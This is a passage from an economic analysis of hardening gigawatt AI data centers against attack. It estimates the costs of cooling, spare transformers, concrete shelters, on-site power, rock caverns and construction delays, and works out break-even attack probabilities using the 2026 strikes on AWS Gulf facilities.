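Water carries heat out of the hall. If it warms by 10°C, a gigawatt site needs ten times the flow of the earlier 100-megawatt hall:

flow = heat / (density × specific heat × temperature rise) = 10⁹ / (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) ≈ 24 cubic meters per second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The pipes are still manageable, because at 2.5 meters a second all of it fits through a tunnel 3.5 meters wide, with a second for the return. Finding somewhere to put the heat is harder than building the tunnels.

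A million cubic meters of granite around a cavern, warmed by 10°C, would absorb the site's heat for only six hours, since a cubic meter takes about 2.2 megajoules to warm by 1°C. Even that would require running the water through closely spaced holes across the whole mass, because heat travels just tens of centimeters through granite in six hours. The Army Corps of Engineers considered rock as a heat sink in *EM 1110-345-950* (1963), a manual on underground nuclear power plants, but warned that the drilling is very costly and that the rock absorbs less heat as it warms.

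A store of cold water works better. The US Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) recommends using an ordinary cooling tower on the surface in peacetime and, at the most deeply buried sites, switching to a sealed underground reservoir after an attack. The Army's Safeguard missile-defense complex in North Dakota had such a reservoir, in a cavern. It also had an underground power plant next to its radar building, according to *MSR / MSCB / MSPP*, a page on the site's history.

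A US Army rule sets the reservoir's volume at 57,000 cubic feet per megawatt-hour of heat, divided by the temperature rise in degrees Fahrenheit. If the water warms from 5°C to 45°C, a rise of 72°F, a gigawatt site needs about 540,000 cubic meters for each day of operation. At the cautious excavation price of $1,000 per cubic meter, the cavern for one day's water costs $0.5 million per megawatt. A radar station could afford several days of storage because it used far less power.

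Groundwater cooling has a similar problem of scale. Equinix, a data center company, draws 12 megawatts of cooling from an aquifer in Amsterdam, according to CleanTechnica's *Can Geothermal Cooling Tame Data Centers' Energy Appetite* (2025). Providing a gigawatt of cooling would take more than 80 such systems.

The best protected option is to cool with water from a large river, a deep lake or the sea. Two kilometer-long tunnels of the size above have a combined volume of about 19,000 cubic meters. Small tunnels cost more per cubic meter than big caverns, but even at $5,000 per cubic meter the pair would cost only $0.1 million per megawatt, before pumps and intakes. The Norwegian mine at Lefdal already uses its fjord for cooling. The builder still has to protect the inlet and outlet, and regulators may object to the discharge of warm water.

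Everywhere else, the heat has to go into the air. Removing a gigawatt with air that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about 83,000 cubic meters a second, some 3,500 times the volume of water needed at the same temperature rise. At 10 meters a second, that air would need an intake and an outlet each larger than a soccer field.

Cooling by evaporating water requires less airflow, but the openings are still large. Epoch AI examined a Google building in Omaha whose seven cooling towers have a total capacity of about 210 megawatts. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across, so a gigawatt of capacity needs 33 towers, with fan openings totaling about 1,600 square meters. Builders can't put a solid roof over that area, and the Army Corps of Engineers called such equipment "extremely vulnerable" to blast.

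### Spares and duplicates

The cheapest approach is to leave the coolers and substation in the open and store replacements elsewhere. Spares can shorten an outage, but they can't keep the site running through an attack.

A complete set of spare transformers would be affordable. In July 2021, Eversource, a New England utility, put the cost of replacing a substation transformer of 60 to 65 megavolt-amperes, which can supply roughly 60 megawatts, at $4 million. Power transformer prices rose 77% after 2019, according to Power Magazine, so the same job might cost up to $7 million today. A gigawatt of computers needs about 1.2 gigawatts at peak, including cooling, which would take 20 of these transformers. A spare for each would cost $80 million to $140 million in total, or about $0.1 million per megawatt of computers.

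Transformers are hard to get. The law firm Foley cites a 2025 survey in which power transformers took 128 weeks on average to arrive. The largest can take four years, according to analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026). Behr (2025) reported in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* that imports were expected to supply 80% of the large high-voltage units in the United States in 2025. Switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits, was quicker at 44 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). An owner who lost every main transformer and had no spares could therefore have $38 million of equipment per megawatt idle for two and a half years.

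Because of these waits, the owner has to order spares years before needing them. Using one transformer design across several campuses also helps, because the campuses can then share spares.

Prices for outdoor coolers are less certain. Swivl, a price guide for contractors, lists liquid cooling systems at $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, and *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous online estimate, puts all of a site's cooling at $1,500 to $4,000. Neither separates the outdoor units from the indoor pumps and pipes, so $1 million to $2 million per megawatt is probably a generous allowance for the outdoor part. That is a quarter to a half of the baseline's $4 million for mechanical plant.

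Coolers may also be easier to replace than transformers. Supermicro sells dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, as factory-tested modules the size of a 40-foot shipping container. Its sales sheet advertises rapid deployment, but that is weak evidence about delivery times.

Spares for all the transformers and a quarter of the coolers would cost $0.3 million to $0.6 million per megawatt. Unplugged spares would have a good chance of surviving an electromagnetic pulse.

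**Duplication.** The owner could instead install a full backup set of coolers and a backup substation on the far side of the campus. If a complete substation costs about two and a half times as much as its transformers, this would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million per megawatt. An attacker would then have to hit both sets, but that may only require twice as many drones.

Two substations also help little if they depend on the same transmission line. Burying the line would protect it from most weapons but cost much more than running it overhead. The engineering firm Commonwealth estimates that one project in Connecticut would cost $838 million underground and $306 million overhead. If a gigawatt campus had to pay a similar difference, its cost would rise by about $0.5 million per megawatt, and the rest of the grid would still be exposed.

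### Concrete around the outdoor plant

Transformers are fairly easy to enclose because they give off little heat for the power they carry. Ukraine's grid operator paid $2.9 million per concrete shelter, so covering 20 transformers at that price would cost $58 million. Doubling that to account for American wages gives $116 million, or about $0.1 million per megawatt.

For coolers, the practical design is a set of thick walls with a heavy grille or screen on top, which stops fragments and sets off drones early but lets air through. If a container-sized module removes one megawatt of heat and needs an equal area for airflow, the coolers take up 60 square meters per megawatt, about the same as the computers. At the prices given earlier for strong buildings, a structure of that size would cost $0.4 million to $0.9 million. The air openings and stronger fans might double that to $0.8 million to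 $1.8 million. This is close to the price of the coolers, so buying a second set could be the better choice against a few drones, while the structure could be better against many.

Blast valves and narrow openings also restrict airflow, so the fans need more power. The US Army warned that as the resistance to airflow rises, fan power soon becomes the largest extra electrical load. A well-protected cooling system therefore needs a bigger power supply.

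A dry cooler's motors, sensors and controls are vulnerable to an electromagnetic pulse, but its metal tubes are not. Supermicro's coolers have electronically controlled variable-speed fans, so a site could have thousands of small circuits outside its shield. *MIL-STD-188-125-1*, the military shielding standard, allows heat exchangers outside the shield but requires special protection for them. A builder might choose simpler motors and keep their controls inside the shielded hall.

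### Generating power on site

Protecting the substation doesn't help if the grid itself fails. Most data centers have diesel generators for this, and the ordinary cost of a facility already includes them. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load.

Diesel engines tolerate blast well. In experiments described by the US Army, pressures of several hundred pounds per square inch had relatively little effect on them when applied to the intake and exhaust together. According to the Army, an engine needs about 50 times as much air for cooling as for burning fuel if it uses evaporative cooling, and about 100 times as much if it uses radiators, so the radiators are again the hard part to protect.

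If a 3-megawatt diesel generator takes up 60 square meters, including space to walk around it, a site needs 24 square meters of generator hall per IT megawatt. At the same building prices, and with the same doubling for air openings, a protected hall costs $0.3 million to $0.7 million per IT megawatt. A site without enough generators would also have to buy more, at up to $1.1 million per megawatt on Bank of America's figures for electrical and cooling items.

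A data center that must run for months without the grid would usually use a gas power plant. Turbine prices will reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. The turbine makes up only 20 to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant (one that uses the turbine's exhaust to drive a second, steam-powered generator), so the complete plant would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. A 9.2-gigawatt gas project planned in Portsmouth would cost $33 billion, or about $3,600 per kilowatt.

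Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, gives a much higher price for "gas turbines" in *5-year waits and rising costs*. He says it rose from $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. His figure is so close to Wood Mackenzie's implied price for a whole plant that it probably covers more than the turbine.

A gas plant costs $2.4 million to $4.3 million per IT megawatt, assuming 1.2 megawatts of generation for each IT megawatt and no spare units. Putting the plant in rock might take another 500 to 1,000 cubic meters of excavation for each megawatt generated, which would add $0.6 million to $1.2 million per IT megawatt. An owner who has to build a gas plant anyway, because the local grid has no spare capacity, should count only the cost of putting it in rock as hardening.

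A simpler turbine without the steam stage may suit a protected site better. It is cheaper to build and needs little cooling, because almost all its waste heat leaves through the exhaust, but it burns more fuel. Both kinds of turbine need a pipeline or stored fuel, and these prices include neither. A nuclear reactor needs no air, which is why the Army Corps of Engineers found reactors attractive for bunkers in 1963, but it requires about twice as much cooling-tower capacity as a diesel plant.

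Turbines are even scarcer than transformers. Noble reports waits of more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for small ones. Siemens Energy has sold out and is filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). A new plant also needs step-up transformers to raise its output to transmission voltage, and the wait for those averaged 144 weeks in the survey Foley cites. A builder who wants protected power before 2030 may have to use many small turbines or diesel generators.

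The table shows each option's cost and its hardening premium h.

| Option | Extra cost, $ million per IT MW | h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave plant exposed; store spare transformers and a quarter of the coolers | 0.3–0.6 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Second set of coolers and second substation | 1.2–2.4 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Concrete around coolers and transformers | 0.9–1.9 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Concrete hall for existing diesels | 0.3–0.7 | 0.03–0.06 |
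| New gas plant in rock | 3.0–5.5 | 0.25–0.46 |

The owner can also protect only part of the load. Enough generation for a tenth of the computers would cost a tenth as much, or $0.3 million to $0.6 million per megawatt averaged over the site. That might keep the most important services running while the other machines were safely switched off.

### Why a quoted premium can look small

A seller can quote a premium of 3% or 100% for the same concrete, depending on how much of the site it covers. The next table starts with a vault around the computers and extends the protection outward.

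| What survives the attack | Total extra cost, $ million per IT MW | h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers only | 0.4–0.9 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Hall with its indoor electrical plant | 2.0–5.0 | 0.17–0.42 |
| Hall, coolers and main transformers | 2.9–6.9 | 0.24–0.58 |
| All of these, plus existing diesels | 3.2–7.6 | 0.27–0.63 |
| Hall, coolers, main transformers and a new gas plant | 5.9–12.4 | 0.49–1.03 |

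The cheapest row is a viable option for an owner who mainly wants to save the chips, but it is misleading to present it as the price of a data center that keeps working. Most of the increase in the last row is the price of an ordinary power plant, so it is a poor guide to the cost of concrete or rock.

Quotes for electromagnetic shielding need the same check. The earlier estimate of $1.0 million to $1.4 million per megawatt covers the hall and the filters on its cables, but *MIL-STD-188-125-1* also requires protected generators that can run the facility without the grid. At the same price per square meter of floor, a steel box around the diesel generators would add a little under $0.1 million per megawatt, not counting shielded air vents.

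## The whole premium compared with the chips

Protecting a gigawatt AI data center would probably add $2 billion to $7 billion to the $38 billion cost of an ordinary one, depending on the type of building. That is 5 to 18% of the purchase price but only 3 to 11% of the yearly cost, because rock and concrete last longer than chips and their cost is spread over more years. These figures assume the site opens on time. If the chips have already arrived, a year's delay wastes about $6 billion, which is more than most kinds of protection cost to build.

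### Adding up the components

For a fair comparison, each build type's total has to cover the hall, the outdoor coolers, the main transformers and the existing diesel generators. The blast-resistant hall, the mine and the cavern have concrete around their outdoor equipment. The shielded surface hall has a steel box around its generators and relies on spare transformers and coolers, which crews would have to install after an electromagnetic pulse. The last row of the table puts a steel shield inside a new cavern, for an owner who wants protection from both bombs and pulses. Each cell gives a low, middle and high figure.

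| Build type | Extra cost, $ million per IT MW | Share of F | Share of S | Share of F + S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shielded surface hall | 1.4 / 1.8 / 3.6 | 12 / 15 / 30% | 5 / 7 / 14% | 4 / 5 / 9% |
| Reused mine or bunker | 0 / 1.9 / 4.2 | 0 / 16 / 35% | 0 / 7 / 16% | 0 / 5 / 11% |
| Blast-resistant hall | 3.2 / 5.4 / 7.6 | 27 / 45 / 63% | 12 / 21 / 29% | 8 / 14 / 20% |
| New deep rock cavern | 3.2 / 5.4 / 7.6 | 27 / 45 / 63% | 12 / 21 / 29% | 8 / 14 / 20% |
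| New cavern with a steel shield | 4.5 / 6.9 / 11.3 | 38 / 58 / 94% | 17 / 27 / 43% | 12 / 18 / 30% |

The extra cost in millions of dollars per megawatt is the same number in billions of dollars for a gigawatt site. A new gas power plant in rock would add $3.0 million to $5.5 million per megawatt to any row.

The low figures assume a compact hall and the cheapest components, and the high figures assume a roomy hall and the most expensive ones. For shields, the middle figures also assume a compact hall, since an owner who planned to weld steel around a building would have good reason to keep it small.

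The figures for a mine depend on its condition. In the low case, the ready-made shell saves a tenth of the facility cost, which pays for concrete around the coolers and generators. In the middle case, the owner spends that saving on leveling floors and installing ventilation. The high case uses the price of an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker. Jones (2026) reports in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that the Kansas firm Survival Condo priced it at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. A compact AI hall needs about 3,200 square feet per megawatt, so the space would cost $2.7 million per megawatt, $1.6 million more than an ordinary shell.

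A cavern gives more protection than a blast-resistant hall for the same price, so where the rock is good, the main reason to reject a cavern is construction time.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range for land and construction costs that starts at $7 million per megawatt. At that price, a cavern costing $5.4 million per megawatt would equal 77% of the facility cost but only 16% of the all-in cost.

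### Real projects and scaled estimates

Nobody has built a protected one-gigawatt AI data center, so every row involves some scaling. The mine row has the best support, since operators run data centers in old mines, though only at tens of megawatts. Excavation prices come from caverns that store oil or treat sewage. The concrete estimate rests on Ukrainian transformer shelters and American hangars. The shielding estimate has the weakest basis, a 1980 calculation for a small building that nobody built, scaled up for size and inflation.

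Survival Condo's owner, Larry Hall, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened underground data center in the US costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. For a compact hall, that is at least $6.5 million per megawatt before power, cooling and servers, or $5.4 million more than an ordinary shell. The estimates above include $2 million to $5 million for the hall, so his price is slightly above the top of the range. But most of the firm's clients want small facilities, where entrances and shafts cost more per square foot.

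Intacture, a data center in the San Romedio mine in the Italian Alps, suggests that the range may be too high. The 5-megawatt site was expected to cost about €50 million, according to Data Center Knowledge's *A Look at the World's First Data Center in an Active Mine*. That is about €10 million per megawatt, close to the price of an ordinary surface hall.

The builders dug new tunnels for it. GPI (2026), an Italian technology company, describes two of them, each 170 meters long, 12 meters wide and 7 meters high. Their combined volume is about 28,600 cubic meters, or 5,700 per megawatt. At the cautious price of $1,000 per cubic meter, excavation alone would have taken more than half the budget, so the real price was probably much lower. But the mine already had access roads and crews on site, which a new cavern would lack.

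### The yearly cost

With Epoch's capital recovery factors, a dollar of chips costs 24 cents a year and a dollar of building costs 13 cents. If protection costs P million dollars per megawatt and lasts as long as the rest of the facility, its share of the yearly cost is

extra yearly share = 0.13 × P / 8.5

The $5.4 million premium for a cavern or blast-resistant hall is 14% of the purchase price. It comes to $0.7 million a year, or 8% of the yearly cost. The premium for the shielded cavern comes to $0.9 million a year, or 11%. The shielded surface hall and the reused mine each add about 3% to the yearly cost.

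For the yearly cost of 1,000 megawatts in ordinary data centers, an owner could run about 920 megawatts in a new cavern, or 900 in a shielded one.

The formula leaves out extra running costs, which are probably small by comparison. If stronger fans and longer pipes raised electricity use by 10%, for example, the annual bill would rise by $0.06 million per megawatt.

### A hall that fits only one generation of chips

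These yearly figures depend on the hall housing several generations of chips. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that higher power density and new cooling requirements can make existing halls costly to retrofit, so buildings financed over decades may not stay useful that long.

Meta will rent Hyperion, a planned 2-gigawatt campus, under five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, and can give up part of the campus at each renewal. If that part then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to cover the shortfall. A bunker with few other possible tenants might sell for less, which would make the guarantee more expensive for Meta.

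If an owner has to write off a $5.4 million cavern after five years, the yearly cost of protection doubles to $1.4 million, or 17% of the yearly cost of an ordinary site. This assumes an interest rate of 10%, which gives a capital recovery factor of 0.26. If the transformers and pumps inside also become worthless because nobody can adapt the hall, writing off the ordinary facility early adds another $1.6 million a year, and protection would raise the yearly cost by 35%.

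Such a complete loss is unlikely, because rock, concrete and steel can house many kinds of cabinet. In any building, the equipment around the cabinets needs replacing sooner than the structure. ARPU, an online publication, puts the life of the building at 20 years, cooling and electrical equipment at 10 to 15 years, and chips at 4 to 5 years.

A refit is a more realistic case. The baseline facility has $9.8 million of electrical and mechanical plant per megawatt. If the owner replaces all of it after six years, and the work costs 30% more underground than on the surface, the extra cost is $2.9 million per megawatt at that point. This comes to about $0.2 million a year when spread over fifteen years with interest. The cavern would then add 11% to the yearly cost instead of 8%.

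The owner can reduce this risk by leaving spare room. Digging a fifth more space than the first chips need costs $0.4 million to $1.0 million per megawatt, or at most $0.13 million a year.

### Which input matters most

The new cavern without a shield adds 8% to the yearly cost in the middle case. Each row of the table shows how that figure changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

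| Input | Range tested | Addition to yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of computers per MW | $48 million to $24 million | 5% to 9% |
| Life of computers | 3 to 7 years | 5% to 10% |
| Power per cabinet | 1,000 to 50 kW | 8% to 9% |
| Price of protection per MW | $3.2 million to $7.6 million | 5% to 12% |
| Life of protection | 50 to 5 years | 6% to 17% |

The protection's lifespan affects the premium more than any other factor, but only when it is short. Cutting it from fifteen years to five raises the premium by almost 9 percentage points, while extending it to fifty lowers it by only 2. An owner therefore gains a lot from a cavern that can house the next two or three generations of chips, but little from making it last for centuries.

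Computer prices range from Bernstein's estimate to the top of Nvidia's range of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, minus $12 billion for the facility. More expensive chips lower the premium as a percentage, but the cavern costs the same. The baseline does not seem to depend on buying from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Google Fort Wayne* projects a cost of $32.7 billion for 863 megawatts of Google's own chips, which is also $38 million per megawatt. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch may have used similar prices for both estimates.

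The power each cabinet draws has little effect on the cost of protection within the range of AI systems, but a large effect for ordinary servers. According to Analysys Mason (2026), cabinets in conventional halls typically draw 5 to 20 kilowatts. At 10 kilowatts per cabinet, each megawatt requires removing about 5,000 cubic meters more rock than at 142 kilowatts, which nearly doubles the cost of protection to $10.4 million. A company that buried its older cloud servers would therefore pay much more per megawatt to protect equipment that is usually worth less.

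Protection adds 25% to the yearly cost if it is at its most expensive, computers are at their cheapest, and the cavern lasts only five years. With the opposite assumptions, it adds about 2%.

### How long construction takes

Ordinary AI campuses go up quickly. Epoch AI found that large American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total site power. The fastest was xAI's Colossus 2, which the company expected to build in 12 months. *Computing at Sea* (2026) gives 18 to 36 months for large sites on land. These campuses open in stages, so the first building can earn money while crews finish the others.

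Underground sites can match this at a small scale. According to GPI, Intacture took just over two years, including design and excavation, from the founding of its operating company in September 2023 to the end of testing in December 2025. Hall expects a new underground data center to take more than three years.

A cavern for a gigawatt data center is a far larger job. JTC, the Singapore agency behind the Jurong oil caverns, says construction there took nine years, with the first two caverns operating by 2014 and the other three finished in 2017. Crews removed an average of 330,000 cubic meters of rock a year. At that pace, excavating for a gigawatt data center would take 6 to 15 years.

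Digging through a deep shaft is slower still. For DUNE, an American neutrino experiment, crews spent almost two years blasting and hauling out close to 800,000 tons of rock, according to UChicago News' *The colossal caverns for Fermilab’s DUNE experiment have been fully excavated*. That is roughly 300,000 cubic meters, or 150,000 a year. The crews had to take their heavy machinery apart to lower it down an existing shaft. Construction began in 2017 and excavation in 2021, according to Physics World's *Excavation of huge caverns complete for the US Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment*, so preparation took longer than excavation.

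A builder in a hurry would need a hillside where trucks can drive straight in through several tunnels. Excavating space for a gigawatt data center in two years would mean digging three to eight times as fast as at Jurong and removing about 270 to 700 truckloads of rock a day. Opening in stages is more realistic. A 100-megawatt section requires excavating 200,000 to 500,000 cubic meters, which would take 7 to 18 months at Jurong's pace once the access tunnel is ready. Later sections would have to be far enough away that blasting did not shake the running computers.

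Shielding can also delay a site's opening. Lifeline Data Centers, an American operator, decided to add protection against electromagnetic pulse to its Fort Wayne facility after the project had begun. Its co-owner Alex Carroll wrote that this "added a year to our timeline" and that the site would accept clients from early 2017. Later that year, Colocation America (2017) still described it as about to open.

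Including the shield in the original plans should reduce the delay, but building it would still compete for time with other work. Epoch AI assumes that an AI building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, while crews install cabinets and networks. At the labor rate in the 1980 study, welding the shield for a compact 100-megawatt hall within those 150 days would take about 740 ironworkers. A smaller crew could save some time by starting on the floor and walls before the roof was complete.

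Blast-resistant concrete probably causes the shortest delay, perhaps a few months, because crews can pour many sections at once and the work needs no unusual skills.

Slow construction delays the opening only if everything else is ready first. *Computing at Sea* reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in several major markets. The Information also lists delays in installing water cooling, starting up chips and getting local approval. An owner who has to wait four years for power could dig a cavern in the meantime without delaying the opening. A company that plans to build as fast as xAI doesn't have that spare time.

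### What a late opening costs

The cost of delay depends mainly on whether the owner has already bought the chips.

If the chips are in storage, the owner wastes the yearly charge on them of $6.2 million per megawatt. At that rate, idle chips cost as much as the whole middle premium after about 3.5 months for a shielded surface hall, 10 months for a blast-resistant hall or a cavern, and 13 months for a shielded cavern. The unfinished hall also ties up money, which costs up to $1.6 million a year.

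An owner who orders the chips later avoids the $6.2 million and may get a newer model, but still pays interest on the unfinished hall and loses any profit the site would have made in that year. That profit could be small or very large. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data center pays back its whole cost in about a year at current on-demand prices, the rates for renting chips without a long contract. Few owners could rent out a gigawatt on those terms, so this estimate gives something close to an upper limit on the profit.

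The table shows the loss from a one-year delay, in millions of dollars per megawatt.

| Yearly income after running costs | Chips already bought | Chips bought later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.8 (just covers the cost of capital) | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 11.7 (half as much again) | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| 38 (pays back in one year) | 38 | 32 |

If a site would earn $11.7 million in a year, opening it a year late costs about as much as the cavern's whole $5.4 million premium, even if the owner has not bought any chips. Demand for AI computing suggests that many sites would earn at least $11.7 million. OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue both roughly tripled in each of three years, according to The Information. Revenue also pays for more computers, so this growth does not prove that each new chip brings in proportionate income. But a company growing that fast would be reluctant to open a site a year late.

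The cost of **falling behind rivals** is harder to estimate. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site planned to match the record when it opens would have less than a third of the record capacity if it opened a year late. A company with several campuses would lose less, because it could send its chips to another site and keep training.

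### Building the shell ahead of need

An owner can avoid most of this cost by starting the slow work early. For a cavern, the protection and the ordinary shell together cost about $6.5 million per megawatt. Holding them empty costs about $0.65 million per megawatt a year in interest at 10%, provided the owner holds off on the transformers, pumps and coolers until the chips are on order. Over two years, the interest comes to about $1.4 million per megawatt, roughly the same as the cost of leaving the chips idle for three months.

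If hardening slows construction, the delay would cost the owner little when chips are scarcer than buildings, because some halls would be waiting for computers anyway. Chips may soon be the scarcer of the two. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027 and suggests that the shortage could move to chips.

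Those 24 gigawatts are at 40 campuses. Most are more than half finished and already have cooling and electrical equipment outdoors, so it is too late to move them into rock caverns. Their owners could still build concrete around that equipment, but a cavern started now would house a later generation of chips.

Building early is also risky, because the owner has to choose the ceiling height and the size of the pipe openings before knowing what the next cabinets will need, and a finished cavern is worth little if the grid connection never comes. A company that cannot wait could put its current chips in an ordinary surface hall and dig a cavern nearby for their replacements. This would avoid the delay, but the first generation of chips would be unprotected for its whole working life.

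## When protection is worth its price

A rock cavern or a blast-resistant hall pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the site by about 1.8 percentage points. A steel shield around the hall pays for itself with a reduction of only 0.4 points. After the Iranian strikes of 2026, an owner in the Gulf could reasonably believe the risk is high enough. The risk in the United States or China is probably lower, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. The calculation also changes if the likely attacker is a rival government, because it can respond to the protection.

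### The break-even calculation

For an owner who cares only about average cost, protection is worth buying if

a × e × L > 0.13 × P

Here a is the yearly chance of an attack that would destroy an ordinary site, and e is the share of those attacks that the protected site would survive. L is the loss in millions of dollars per IT megawatt, P is the price of protection in the same unit, and 0.13 is the capital recovery factor for buildings. Protection therefore reduces the yearly chance of loss by a × e. The break-even attack probability is the value of a at which the two sides are equal.

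Doubling the facility cost, for example, adds $12 million per megawatt, or $1.56 million a year. An attack that destroyed everything would cost $38 million per megawatt, so the protection breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of such an attack by 1.56 / 38, or 4.1 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for cheaper protection, then includes lost profit in the loss.

| Protection | Yearly cost, $ million per MW | Break-even, equipment and building only | With modest lost profit | With very high lost profit |
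| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel shield around the hall (h = 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.4 points | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New cavern or blast-resistant hall (h = 0.45) | 0.70 | 1.8 points | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| New cavern with a steel shield (h = 0.58) | 0.90 | 2.4 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Doubling the facility cost (h = 1) | 1.56 | 4.1 points | 3.4 | 1.6 |

A 1.8% yearly chance of destruction adds up to about 24% over a building's fifteen-year life. An owner who buys a cavern purely to protect the investment is therefore betting that an ordinary site would face at least that risk.

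The last two columns assume that rebuilding takes two years. Over that time, the owner loses the price of the equipment plus any profit above the $7.8 million a year that covers the cost of capital. Adding all the lost revenue would count some of it twice, because chips are worth buying only for the revenue they bring in. A site that earns $11.7 million a year after running costs loses an extra $7.8 million over the two years. A site that earns back its whole price in a year loses an extra $60 million, though few sites could earn that much.

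The break-even is higher for older equipment. Four-year-old chips are worth much less than $26 million per megawatt, and if the equipment and building have lost half their value on average, the cavern's break-even doubles to 3.7 points. But if the owner needs the computing power back immediately, the full price measures the loss better, because new chips may be the only ones for sale.

If a cavern would survive only half of the attacks that would destroy a surface site, it is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of such an attack is at least 3.7%. If it would survive only a quarter, the chance must be at least 7.4%. Protection can also help by leading the attacker to choose another target. A Ukrainian member of parliament says this has happened with Russian strikes on transformers. The owner gains as much from a diverted attack as from one the protection stops, unless it hits another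 of the owner's campuses, but the country may gain nothing from the diversion.

Protecting only the computers is much easier to justify than keeping them running. A vault costs $0.4 million to $0.9 million per megawatt and protects $26 million of equipment, so it breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of losing that equipment by 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points. Concrete around the coolers and transformers costs $0.9 million to $1.9 million per megawatt. If an attack on them would otherwise cost about $6 million, including six months of income and about $2 million in repairs, the concrete breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of that loss by 2 to 4 points.

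### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several physically separate "availability zones", so that one can take over if another has a fire or power cut. The March 2026 strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

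Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. In messages reproduced by 404 Media, it initially estimated several hours for the first UAE zone, then "at least a day". About two months later, the company expected repairs to take months and had suspended some billing, Tom's Hardware reported. By then, drones and missiles had hit the sites several times. In April, the disruption of a second Bahrain zone had taken the whole Bahrain region offline.

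On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so that region will have been out of service for at least most of a year.

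Most customers avoided the worst of this by moving. Amazon said these customers had restored backups in other regions or copied data that was still accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An AI company could similarly keep copies of its models abroad, but replacing a gigawatt of chips would be much harder.

Amazon has disclosed little about the cost of the damage to its data centers. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a report to US regulators for January to March, lists $447 million of "other operating expense", up from $308 million a year earlier. It attributes the total mainly to the damaged data centers, other write-downs and the gradual write-off of intangible assets, but gives no separate figures. The damage charge was therefore probably below $447 million, and it excludes anything that happened after March. Amazon also gave customers about $150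 million in credits, according to a Forbes figure repeated in DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026). Amazon's insurance excludes acts of war.

These losses were small for the company. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income in the third quarter and that sales were 39% higher than a year before. At baseline prices, $447 million would buy only about 12 megawatts of AI data center capacity, so the strikes are a poor guide to what an owner could lose at a much larger site.

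Iran has threatened such a site. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to The Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

### Estimating a yearly risk from one war

Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* calls the strikes the first disruption of its kind. A single event shows that the risk is real but provides very little evidence of how large it is.

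Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019, so it had run data centers in the Gulf for about seven years before a war damaged them. One war in seven years suggests a yearly chance of about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 55% if such wars happen at random at a constant rate. Only the cheapest protection would be worth buying at the low end of that range, while at the high end it might be better not to build in the Gulf at all.

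The record for the United States is just as inconclusive. Twenty years without a military attack on an American data center is consistent with a yearly chance of up to 14% of one somewhere in the country. The chance for any particular building would be far lower, unless the attacker had a reason to choose it. The largest AI campuses are probably more attractive targets than ordinary cloud sites, so even a long peaceful record for cloud sites would not establish how likely an attack on an AI campus is.

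The yearly risk of losing a site to war is the chance of a war that reaches the site multiplied by the chance that such a war destroys it. If the chance of a war that reaches the site is 1% a year, a cavern cannot pay for itself on the value of the equipment alone, even if the war would certainly destroy an ordinary site. If the chance is 10%, the cavern pays for itself if the war would have about a one-in-five chance of destroying an ordinary site. An owner near the Gulf might find both the 10% and the one-in-five estimates plausible. An owner in Texas would need to expect an attack on the American mainland, and an owner in inland China would need to expect an attack deep inside that country.

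The weapons would also differ. A war between the United States and China could involve heavy penetrating bombs or nuclear weapons, so a blast-resistant hall would survive a smaller share of attacks than it would of Iran's drone strikes. In peacetime, smuggled drones or a truck bomb are more plausible inside either country, and the cheaper forms of protection work best against those.

Shielding against electromagnetic pulse is the hardest case to judge. It needs the smallest reduction in risk to break even, but an attack of this kind has never happened in a war. A pulse would also make computers scarcer, so those that survived might be more valuable if enough of the economy remained to use them.

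### What else the money could buy

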